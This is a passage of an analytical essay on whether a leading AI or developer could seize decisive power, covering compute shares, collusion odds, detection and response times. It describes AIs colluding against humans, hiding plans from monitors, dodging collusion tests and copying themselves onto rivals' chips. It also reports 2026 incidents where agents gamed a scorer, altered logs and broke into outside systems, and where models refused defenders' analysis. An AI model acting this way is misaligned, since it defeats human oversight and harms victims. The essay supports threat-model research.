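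The public models show much less of this acceleration. Their time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November, and thezvi notes that the acceleration in Anthropic's scores becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Rivals who watch only public releases could therefore miss a speedup while it is happening.

The leader may also speed up before its rivals do. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both sides double their capability every four months. The leader's doubling time then falls to two months, and its rival makes the same improvement six months later. During those six months the leader doubles three times and the rival one and a half times, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's rises from 2 to 5.7 and stays there. The lag grows only from four months to five, so measuring the lead in months understates how much it has grown.

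### Why twice the horizon isn't twice the power

Even on METR's own tasks, a model with twice the time horizon doesn't succeed twice as often. Claude Mythos Preview had about an even chance at 16-hour tasks and an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, at four-hour tasks. Making the task four times shorter therefore multiplied its odds by four. If that pattern holds for other lengths and models,

odds of success = time horizon ÷ task length.

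A leader with a 16-hour horizon then completes half of 16-hour tasks, and a rival with an eight-hour horizon completes a third. A rival with a tenth of the leader's horizon completes about 9%.

But a small advantage can add up over a long plan. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each as hard as a four-hour task, and that a single failure ruins it. If the leader succeeds at each step 80% of the time and the rival 67%, the leader completes the whole plan 11% of the time and the rival less than 2%. A twofold difference in time horizon becomes a sixfold difference in the chance of success, although both chances are so low that neither AI would be wise to try.

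Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard does not measure reliability, which matters a great deal to anyone who gets only one attempt. If we extend the formula to a 99% chance of success, the leader's horizon falls from 16 hours to about ten minutes. METR has not measured horizons at that level, which would take many more tasks, and the curve may have a different shape there.

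The tasks also leave out much of what a takeover would involve. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An AI trying to seize power would face opponents who respond to its actions, and it might not recover from its first error.

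Real research is already much harder for AI than METR's tests. Naam compares the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores with data on work inside AI companies. He finds that the implied horizon is 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The real horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. If the leader's and its rival's horizons shrank by the same factor, the ratio between their capabilities would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If that horizon took a year to double, a four-month lag would put the rival behind by a factor of only 1.26.

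The gap is widest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed new tests of AI as part of METR's November update, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Time horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks when METR compared them, and METR's January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A leader whose plan needs good judgement or physical work gets little help from a long software horizon, unless it can persuade or pay people to do the rest.

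## What share of the world's cognitive labor a leader would need

A time horizon describes a single copy of a model. In a real contest, the leader and its rivals would each run many copies of their best systems, so the number of chips on each side matters as well as the quality of the models. A company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would need software nine times as efficient as everyone else's to do half of the world's AI thinking. At the recent pace of progress, that means a lead of about 13 months, much longer than the leading American companies have over one another. This assumes that all the rivals resist. The necessary lead is shorter if some stand aside, and shorter still if some join the leader.

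### From chips to thinking

The amount of thinking a group's AI can do depends on the group's computing power and on how much useful work its software gets out of each chip. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. If developers used all these gains to run more copies, the AI "population" would grow 25-fold a year.

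We can compare a leader with its rivals in the same way. Let c be the leader's fraction of the world's AI computing power, and let e be the efficiency of its software as a multiple of its rivals'. Let k be the fraction of the rivals' capacity that actually opposes the leader. The leader's share of the contested total is then

share = c·e ÷ (c·e + k(1 − c)).

To supply half of the world's cognitive labor, the leader needs e = k(1 − c) ÷ c. If efficiency doubles every T months, that requires a lead of T × log₂(e) months.

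| Leader's part of world compute | Rivals that oppose it | Efficiency needed for half | Lead, if efficiency doubles every four months | Lead, if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 19 times | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10% | All | 9 times | 13 months | 3 months |
| 10% | Half | 4.5 times | 9 months | 2 months |
| 25% | All | 3 times | 6 months | 1.6 months |

Four months is a reasonable doubling time for efficiency, and it also happens to be the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon. If costs fall tenfold each year, the work done per dollar doubles every 3.6 months. Part of that fall comes from better chips, which have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Without the improvement in chips, the doubling time is about four months. With the six months that Sytsma used for effective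 compute, every lead in the fourth column would be 50% longer.

The table is a simplified calculation, not a forecast. It leaves out human work and assumes that every rival is equally far behind. It also assumes that quantity can replace quality, so that nine copies of a worse AI do as much as one AI that is nine times better. That is plausible for tasks such as checking a million computers for signs of a break-in, which rivals can divide among many copies, but much less plausible for finding a flaw that the worse AI cannot understand. The Forethought paper points out that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, although human brains differ only modestly in size. The formula understates the leader's advantage when a contest depends on such work.

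### What the largest laboratories have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world then had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, assuming chips take three months to install after delivery. The last three columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming that every rival opposes the leader and that efficiency doubles every four months.

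| Developer | H100 equivalents | Part of world total | Efficiency needed for half | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 8 times | 12 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 9 times | 13 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 12 times | 15 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 15 times | 16 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 25 times | 19 months |

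The ranking of the top developers is uncertain because Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. If chips take six months to install, the world total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to about 15%. Even so, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, image generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

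In reality, some rivals lag further behind than others. Suppose that OpenAI leads, the other four developers are two months behind, and everyone else runs open-weight models that are eight months behind. If efficiency doubles every four months, OpenAI does 24% of the world's AI thinking. With a doubling time of two months it does 38%, and with one month it does 61%. So if progress became four times as fast and rivals stayed the same number of months behind, a leader could go from about a quarter of the total to well over half without more chips or a longer lead.

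The leading companies are also buying chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If that continued for two more years, OpenAI would have about 19% of the total at the end of 2027 and would need a lead of only eight months. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expected the leading company to have about 20% by then. His forecast of the world total has been fairly accurate so far. He predicted 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and reach about 80% within five years. Epoch doubts that they could keep buying that fast unless AI greatly sped up the economy, because spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

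### Owners, users and states

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Google DeepMind uses less than half of Google's chips. If it had all of them, it would need a lead of six months instead of 13.

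Renting computing power makes a leader easier to stop, because the provider can cut it off. Some providers are also competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire SpaceXAI data centre. But a provider will cut off a good customer only if it knows that something is wrong. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggests that AIs could exploit security holes to appear to be doing a company's work while using its servers for their own plans.

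A misaligned AI could have a larger c than its developer. The developer controls only the copies it runs, but the AI may also have copies on cloud companies' servers, where customers use it without going through the developer. Epoch guesses that these copies would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States produces only a quarter of the world's output, well short of the half that Davidson thought a country would need to outgrow everyone else. But if the American government commandeered every AI chip on its territory, it would have well over half of the world's AI cognitive labor, even without a lead in software. China would need to be 13 months ahead of everyone in software, or 11 months ahead of the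 United States alone, and it is now about half a year behind.

China's figure is uncertain because smuggled chips may make up a third of its total. Domestic chip production is unlikely to raise that figure much soon. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese manufacturer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

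So in a contest between states, the crowded-world argument has to depend on the American government not controlling the chips, rather than on rivals having more computing power than the leader. Competing private companies own the chips, and the government would have to seize them or persuade the companies to hand them over.

### Copies against people

So far we have compared AI only with other AI, but people would resist too. In 2022 Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its creator could run. He assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The same amount of computation used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than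 100 times the American armed forces.

He pictured this happening around 2036. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made a similar estimate for GPT-5, using OpenAI's actual computing power. It estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at a normal speed for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a programmer's daily work, and by that measure its output would equal that of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

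These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, and 7 million is about 0.14% of the world's working-age population. At 25-fold growth a year, though, they would match that population in about two years. Hardware may be improving faster than the Forethought paper assumed, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But newer models often use more computation on each problem, so the same chips run fewer of them at once.

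Others expect fewer copies but much faster ones. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects clusters of the size planned for about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

We can include people in the formula by adding their work to the rivals' side. Suppose the people who oppose the leader do as much useful thinking as all the world's AI chips would do with the rivals' software. A leader with 10% of the chips then needs software 19 times as efficient as its rivals', instead of nine times. If efficiency doubles every four months, the leader must be 17 months ahead instead of 13. This difference shrinks as AI improves, because people's work halves relative to the AI's each time both sides'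 software doubles in efficiency.

### Whether half is the right mark

A leader might win with much less than half of the world's cognitive labor, and might not win even with half. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied the similar question of how many soldiers a side needs to beat a larger or better one. He found that the answer depends on how the two sides fight.

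Under Lanchester's linear law, which applies when soldiers fight one-on-one or fire blindly into an area where the enemy may be, each side's strength is its numbers multiplied by the quality of each soldier. Under his square law, which applies when every soldier can aim at any enemy, the larger side can concentrate its fire, so strength is quality multiplied by the square of the numbers.

Suppose a leader runs a tenth of the world's AI copies and everyone else opposes it. Under the linear law, the leader matches its rivals if each of its copies is nine times as good as one of theirs. It then has half of the quality-adjusted total, the threshold in our formula. Under the square law, each copy must be 81 times as good, which gives the leader 90% of the total. If quality doubles every four months, that requires a lead of 25 months instead of 13. The leader could do better by using its efficiency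 to run more copies instead of better ones. With software nine times as efficient, it could run as many copies as all its rivals together, each as good as theirs, and the sides would be equal under either law.

The square law can also lower the mark, because a leader that fights its rivals one at a time never faces their combined numbers. Count each rival's force as 1. After beating the first rival, a leader with a force of A has √(A² − 1) left, so it can beat n equal rivals in turn if A is greater than √n. The share it needs at the start is

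1 ÷ (1 + √n).

That is 41% against two rivals, 31% against five and 25% against nine. The figure for five happens to be close to the 30% of research that Kokotajlo thought might be enough, but he was thinking about secrets, not battles. Under the linear law, the leader gains nothing by fighting rivals separately and still needs half.

Some contests have no threshold share of cognitive labor that a leader must reach to win. Suppose that whoever first finds a weakness in the world's computers wins, and that each group's chance of finding it first is proportional to how much thinking it does. A leader with 10% of the thinking has a 10% chance of winning, and one with 60% has a 60% chance. If a leader must instead win most of nine such races, the first leader's chance falls to about 0.1% and the second's rises to 73%. A majority therefore matters more when a takeover requires many separate successes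 than when a single discovery can decide the outcome.

The balance between attack and defence matters as much. If each unit of defensive work cancels three units of attack, an attacking leader needs 75% of the total. If one unit of attack defeats ten of defence, as might happen with an engineered disease, the leader needs only 9%. It is hard to say which case a conflict between AI systems would resemble, so half is best treated as the middle of a wide range.

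### Rivals that stand aside

The formula is just as sensitive to k, the fraction of the rivals' capacity that opposes the leader. A leader with 10% of the world's chips and no software lead has half of the capacity in the contest if 89% of its rivals' capacity stays out.

Rivals may not resist the leader even if they would all be better off resisting together. Suppose nine equal rivals each value stopping the leader at 100, and each can raise the chance of stopping it by ten percentage points by giving up something it values at 20. A rival's own effort gains it only 10, so it prefers to leave the job to the others. If all nine joined, each would give up 20 and gain 90. They could solve this with a treaty that punished anyone who stayed out, but negotiating one takes time, and each would have to trust the others to keep it.

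Napoleon's opponents suffered heavy defeats because they failed to unite against him. Austria and Russia lost to him at Austerlitz in 1805 while Prussia stayed neutral. Prussia then fought him in 1806 and lost at Jena before the Russian army could help. The three did not all fight him together until 1813, when they defeated him at Leipzig.

The threat may also be hard to recognise. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, AIs set up a base on property that their human allies legally own. People can see that the AIs want independence and are gathering resources, but they can't tell how dangerous the AIs are. The base is soon strong enough that governments hesitate to attack it. A rival that waits for proof of the danger contributes nothing to k in the meantime.

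Other rivals may be willing to resist a takeover but unable to. For example, a chip used to choose Instagram advertisements does nothing to stop one. If only the five large American developers count, k is about 0.31 when OpenAI leads. OpenAI then needs software only 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals' software, which corresponds to a lead of just over five months instead of 12. With a two-month lead, it would have about 36% of this smaller total.

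Open-weight models are less efficient than the leader's, but if the owners of idle chips had prepared, they could very quickly use these models to oppose the leader.

### AIs that side with the leader

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to one in which AIs have different goals from humans and will work together against humans. In that case, he says, we should compare all the AIs with all the humans, regardless of how many companies the AIs came from. He assumes for the purpose of the essay that the AIs would work together.

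An ally is worth more to the leader than a bystander, because it leaves one side and joins the other. If a fraction d of the rivals' capacity joins the leader, its side has

(c·e + d(1 − c)) ÷ (c·e + d(1 − c) + k(1 − c)).

A leader that starts with 10% of the chips, no lead, and everyone else opposed needs 44% of its rivals' capacity to join it to reach half of the world's cognitive labor. A four-month lead, which doubles its efficiency, lowers that to 39%. The length of the lead therefore matters much less than whether the other AIs cooperate.

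The AIs may not decide independently. Rodriguez quotes Kokotajlo as saying that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there are "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Suppose there are ten such minds of equal size, and the first to attempt a takeover needs four of the other nine to join. If each has a 20% chance of joining and they decide independently, the chance that at least four join is about 9%. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 20%. With millions of independent minds, it would be almost zero, because very close to a fifth would join, which is too few. So protection depends much more on how many different minds there are than on how many copies are running. Developers who train on similar data, or on one another's models, may be reducing the number of different minds.

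Misaligned AIs have reasons to distrust one another. They may want different things, and once people are no longer an obstacle, the stronger could turn on the weaker, as in Davidson's blocs of countries. An AI that expects betrayal might do better by siding with people, especially if they offer it something in return. But if very capable AIs can cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky thinks they might, they could agree in advance how to divide what they win.

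Arranging a plot is also risky. If an AI approaches four others, each with a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 41%. If it has to approach all nine to find four allies, the chance falls to 13%. Even one AI loyal to people can therefore do a lot of good, if the plotters cannot identify it and someone believes its report.

But AIs might not need to plot. Karnofsky compares them to people living under an unpopular government, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up together when they see they could win. Each AI could behave well for years and join only after another had begun, so there would be no plot to report. Experiments in which researchers invite models to collude could also miss this kind of AI, because a model waiting for a real opportunity would refuse to collude if it recognised the test.

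A leader without allies could still take its rivals' chips. If it has 10% of the world's computing power and software three times as efficient as theirs, it does a quarter of the world's cognitive labor. If it then breaks into a sixth of its rivals' chips and runs itself on them, its share rises to half. Karnofsky thinks this would be especially dangerous in a world that had deliberately kept AI scarce, where a single AI could copy itself onto servers with little competition for the space. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." On this point a crowded world is safer, since most of the chips would already be running someone else's AI.

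## How long decisive action takes and how fast rivals respond

Even a leader with enough chips and allies needs time to carry out a takeover, and its rivals can use that time to stop it. In published accounts, the whole process takes from a few months to more than a decade, though the visible part may last only hours. In the AI incidents of 2026, between nine days and nearly four months passed before anyone identified whose AI was responsible. With delays like these, rivals could stop a fast takeover only if they discovered it while the leader was still preparing.

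### Two ways to run out of time

The leader's action time, D, has a covert part, in which it prepares and hides what it is doing, and an open part, in which rivals can see that something is wrong. The response time, R, has four parts, and both clocks start at the first hostile step, so

D = preparation + execution

R = detection + attribution + decision + effective action.

If rivals are already strong enough to stop the leader, the leader fails when they respond before it has finished (R < D). If they are too weak at first, the leader can still fail if they become strong enough before it has finished. If stopping the leader takes roughly the ability it has on the first day, this happens when L < D, and the leader can avoid it only by holding its rivals back.

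Rivals may need less ability than the leader has, or more. Suppose they need f times the leader's starting ability, and everyone's capability doubles every T months. They get there after

L + T × log₂(f)

months. Take a rival four months behind and a doubling time of four months, which is about the recent figure for METR's time horizon. If stopping the plan takes half of the leader's ability, the rival is strong enough today. If it takes twice the leader's ability, the rival needs eight months, and then more time to act.

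Kokotajlo expected a leader in this position to sabotage its rivals. Sabotage would lengthen L, but it is also a hostile step, so the rivals' response time would start with the sabotage, possibly months before the leader is ready for anything else.

Concealment changes the first condition. If the leader hides its preparation completely, its rivals detect nothing until the open part begins. Detection then takes exactly as long as preparation, and we can subtract the same number from both sides of R < D, which leaves

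attribution + decision + effective action < execution.

A perfectly hidden plan could take five years, and rivals would still have only the last few hours or days in which to react.

### From coups to slow dominance

Coups are the fastest route with a long historical record. Portuguese officers began organising in September 1973 and brought down their government in less than a day on April 25, 1974. Coup attempts failed after about 18 hours in Spain in 1981 and after three days in the Soviet Union in 1991. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled a widely used list of coups, count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, about half of the 457 attempts they found between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. If holding power for a week is enough to secure it, a coup takes about a week to carry out.

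Foreign rivals rarely respond that fast. When a coup fails, it is usually because people inside the country refuse to go along with it. South Korea's president declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, and the National Assembly voted against it about two and a half hours later.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about *AI-Enabled Coups*, his report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Their central worry is that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped coups in the past, so that a few people could seize power without persuading anyone else. Fewer people would also know about the plan. If each conspirator had a 2% chance of giving it away each month, 30 conspirators would have a 1.4% chance of keeping it secret for seven months, while three would have a 65% chance.

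But the armed forces would first have to depend on AI that obeyed the plotters, and armies usually take years to adopt new systems. AI might therefore lengthen the preparation for a coup while making it harder to notice. Near-peers offer little protection against this unless the armed forces also use their AI, or use it to check the leader's.

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI appears in September 2027. In the ending where AI takes over, it and its successors prepare for almost three years, winning people's trust and building up a robot economy, before they attack in mid-2030. The attack takes hours. The leading Chinese project is only about two months behind in autumn 2027, so L is far shorter than D. The takeover still succeeds because the Chinese AI is also misaligned and the two AIs make a deal. So even rivals that catch up in time to stop the leader may not want to.

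Other AI scenarios could be much quicker. Kokotajlo thought it possible that superhuman AI could build nanobots within months. If so, the AI would no longer have to wait for factories.

A leader that pulls ahead only by outgrowing everyone else needs years, unless its capital doubles as fast as in Davidson's nine-month industrial race. The table compares the routes, using Sytsma's simulations for the last route.

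| Route | Covert preparation | Open execution | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup without AI | Months (seven in Portugal) | Hours to about a week | Enough soldiers and officials obey |
| Coup with AI | Probably years | Hours to about a week | The armed forces rely on AI that obeys the plotters |
| Takeover in *AI 2027* | Almost three years | Hours | The rival AI joins in |
| The United States outgrows the rest | None | 1.6 years or more | Capital doubles yearly and others stand still |
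| A bloc reaches 100 times its rival's income | None | 3 years at the fastest, typically 10 | AI strongly accelerates its own improvement |

All of these take longer than the roughly two-month gap between the leading American companies, and only the ordinary coup might fit into the four-to-eight-month gap between the best American and Chinese models. So on almost every route, rivals would reach the level of ability the leader started with before the leader had finished. This supports the crowded-world argument, provided that the rivals know what is happening and want to prevent it.

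If one actor gains dominance slowly through economic growth, its rivals will know almost immediately what is happening and who is responsible, because growth figures are public. However, the leader never does anything on a particular day that obviously calls for a response, so its rivals could spend years debating whether it has become too strong.

### Four incidents and their delays

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems without their developers intending it. The developers and victims later published enough dates to show how long each part of the response took.

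In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the attack within days and ended it two days after that, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

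According to OpenAI's August account, an alert on July 19 led its staff to investigate, and on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, they linked it to their own agents. The two companies established the link by comparing evidence. Two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 20, had shut down the main workloads by July 23, stopped all training of the model on July 25, and shut down another version of it on July 29. Counting from July 11, R was between 9 and 18 days, depending on which of these steps counts as an effective response.

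Hugging Face did not need to know who the attacker was to shut it out. Defenders can sometimes protect a single target without identifying the attacker, but they need to identify it to stop it from trying elsewhere.

The Australian case was much slower. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia) and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from government documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed the agency responsible, which did not read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the problem and took the portal offline on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach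 on September 19.

The shutdown came 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the agency then took five days to check the report and decide what to do. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Yet the Australians learned who was responsible only because OpenAI told them, which a leader attempting a takeover would not do.

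OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic discovered three incidents on July 24, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations on July 27 and made the incidents public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed them.

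In May, Google's Gemini had also entered three companies' systems. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, informed the affected AI developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says it notified the three companies and the federal authorities. It told the public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

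| Incident | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Victim learned who did it | Public learned who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 11 | September 23 |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Google's cases | May | End of July | Unknown | September |

Human intruders can go unnoticed for weeks too. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by a security company that investigates break-ins, reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery in 2025, up from 11. Mandiant attributes the rise to some intruders staying hidden for longer. The true median may be higher, because the figure leaves out intruders nobody has found.

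We can use these figures to estimate how risky a long preparation would be. If a plan has the same chance of coming to light every day, and half of all plans come to light within m days, the chance of keeping one secret for d days is

2^(−d/m).

With a median of 14 days, a seven-month plan has about a 0.003% chance of succeeding. With a median of 90 days, which is closer to the Australian and Anthropic cases, the same plan has a 20% chance, and a plan as long as the one in *AI 2027* has a 0.05% chance.

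Some plotters are much better at hiding than others. If one leading AI in ten hides so well that it is never caught, then one plan in ten stays secret no matter how long it takes. Those AIs would probably be the most capable ones, which rivals most need to catch. So a long preparation would be very dangerous for an average intruder, but perhaps not for an AI that can hide better than its rivals can detect it.

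### How far the incidents carry over

None of the agents in these cases was trying to take over anything. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

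The measured delays could be longer or shorter than those in a takeover. Australian officials classed the Medicare breach as "low" in impact, and they would surely have responded faster if an AI had been disabling the power grid. But OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to fail them for cheating. An AI planning a takeover would have much stronger reasons to hide its actions, and it would be hiding them from everyone rather than just a scorer.

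People also did much of the detecting and made nearly all of the decisions, and near-peer AIs might be far quicker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's first warning came from an AI system that sorts through security alerts. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 computers before the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour.

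Some of the delay arose because OpenAI did not run the automatic review system from its commercial products during the tests. When it later applied the system to some of the agents' runs, it found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. If OpenAI is right, it could have discovered the break-in up to nine days earlier without better AI.

Hugging Face's experience also gives some direct support to the crowded-world argument. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It was several months behind the leading models but good enough for the analysis, and no American company could withdraw it. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the most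 restrictive filters, but OpenAI could withdraw that access.

However, no rival AI developer detected any of the four incidents. Hugging Face discovered the break-in as the victim, OpenAI and Anthropic found evidence in their own records, and Google heard from a contractor. The crowded-world argument requires near-peers to notice what the leader is doing, but in 2026 they learned about one another's runaway agents from press releases and newspapers.

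### Deciding in time

Even if rivals get much better at detection, they might still spend weeks deciding what to do, which could make the early warning useless. Suppose detection takes five days, attribution four, the decision 21 and effective action five, so that R is 35 days. If AI makes detection and attribution 100 times faster, R falls only to about 26 days. A leader that had reached the open part of its plan and needed one more week would still win.

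OpenAI's records give the objection some support. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop. The agents then overloaded an internal system, which OpenAI took offline on July 5. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the public internet. As early as May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access, but the managers in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of this.

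OpenAI has since admitted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The delay came from staff misjudging the warning, not from negotiation, since OpenAI owned the computers and needed nobody's permission to stop. The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on a similar decision. Researchers find evidence against the misaligned AI within about a month, and the committee in charge then votes either to keep using it, which leads to the takeover, or to slow down, which avoids the takeover.

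Institutions can decide quickly when the danger and the culprit are both obvious, as the South Korean parliament did. When a state hides its preparations, detection can take up more of R than the decision does, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The first Soviet missiles reached Cuba in early September, and an American spy plane photographed them on October 14. President Kennedy learned of them on October 16, announced a naval blockade on October 22, and put it into effect on October 24. Detection took about five weeks, and the decision took six days.

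The harm from a slow decision depends on when rivals detect the plan. If the leader needs two years and its rivals discover the plan after a month, they can argue for three weeks about how to respond and still have 22 months left. If they discover it only when the leader acts openly, three weeks is probably too long. Faster detection therefore helps most when it lets rivals discover the plan during the preparation period, and helps little when it only gains them part of an hour in a one-day coup.

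Rivals could also decide beforehand how to respond, as nuclear states do when they plan their retaliation. A cloud company might have a standing rule to suspend an AI project's computing whenever a monitor raised certain alarms. The rule could be more drastic if false alarms were rare. Suppose a detector checks ten projects every day and never misses a takeover attempt, but raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks. It would raise about 37 false alarms a year. If a real attempt happened once in ten years, only one alarm in 366 would be real. If only one check in 10,000 raised a false alarm, roughly one alarm in five would be real.

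On those odds, companies might agree to an automatic pause of a few hours, but they would be unlikely to agree to an automatic attack on a competitor's data centre. The pause would have to last long enough for someone to find out what was happening. OpenAI took about a day after the July 19 alert to find the link with Hugging Face, even with its own records and the victim's help. A rival would probably have neither.

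## What past technological leads achieved and what nuclear weapons change

The estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive rests on Kokotajlo's claim that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead has been enough to dominate the world. The claim is hard to test because nobody has ever been 30 years ahead of everyone else. Several countries have been far ahead of particular opponents, and their leads often helped small forces beat much larger ones, but gave them little control over rivals who were only slightly behind.

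| Case | Length of the lead | Relative size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Centuries in metals and guns | About 500 Spaniards landed in an empire of several million | The empire fell in just over two years |
| Spain in Peru, 1532–1572 | Centuries in metals and guns | 168 Spaniards entered an even larger empire | Emperor captured in 1532, full control after 40 years |
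| Britain, about 1770–1870 | 12 to 20 years for single machines, decades for whole industries | About 2% of the world's people | A worldwide empire, but no control over other industrial powers |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Four years, in one weapon | An economy about three times the Soviet Union's | No control over the Soviet Union |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 20 to 30 years | Similar numbers of troops, but a far larger economy | Iraq left Kuwait, but its government survived |

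### The Spanish conquests

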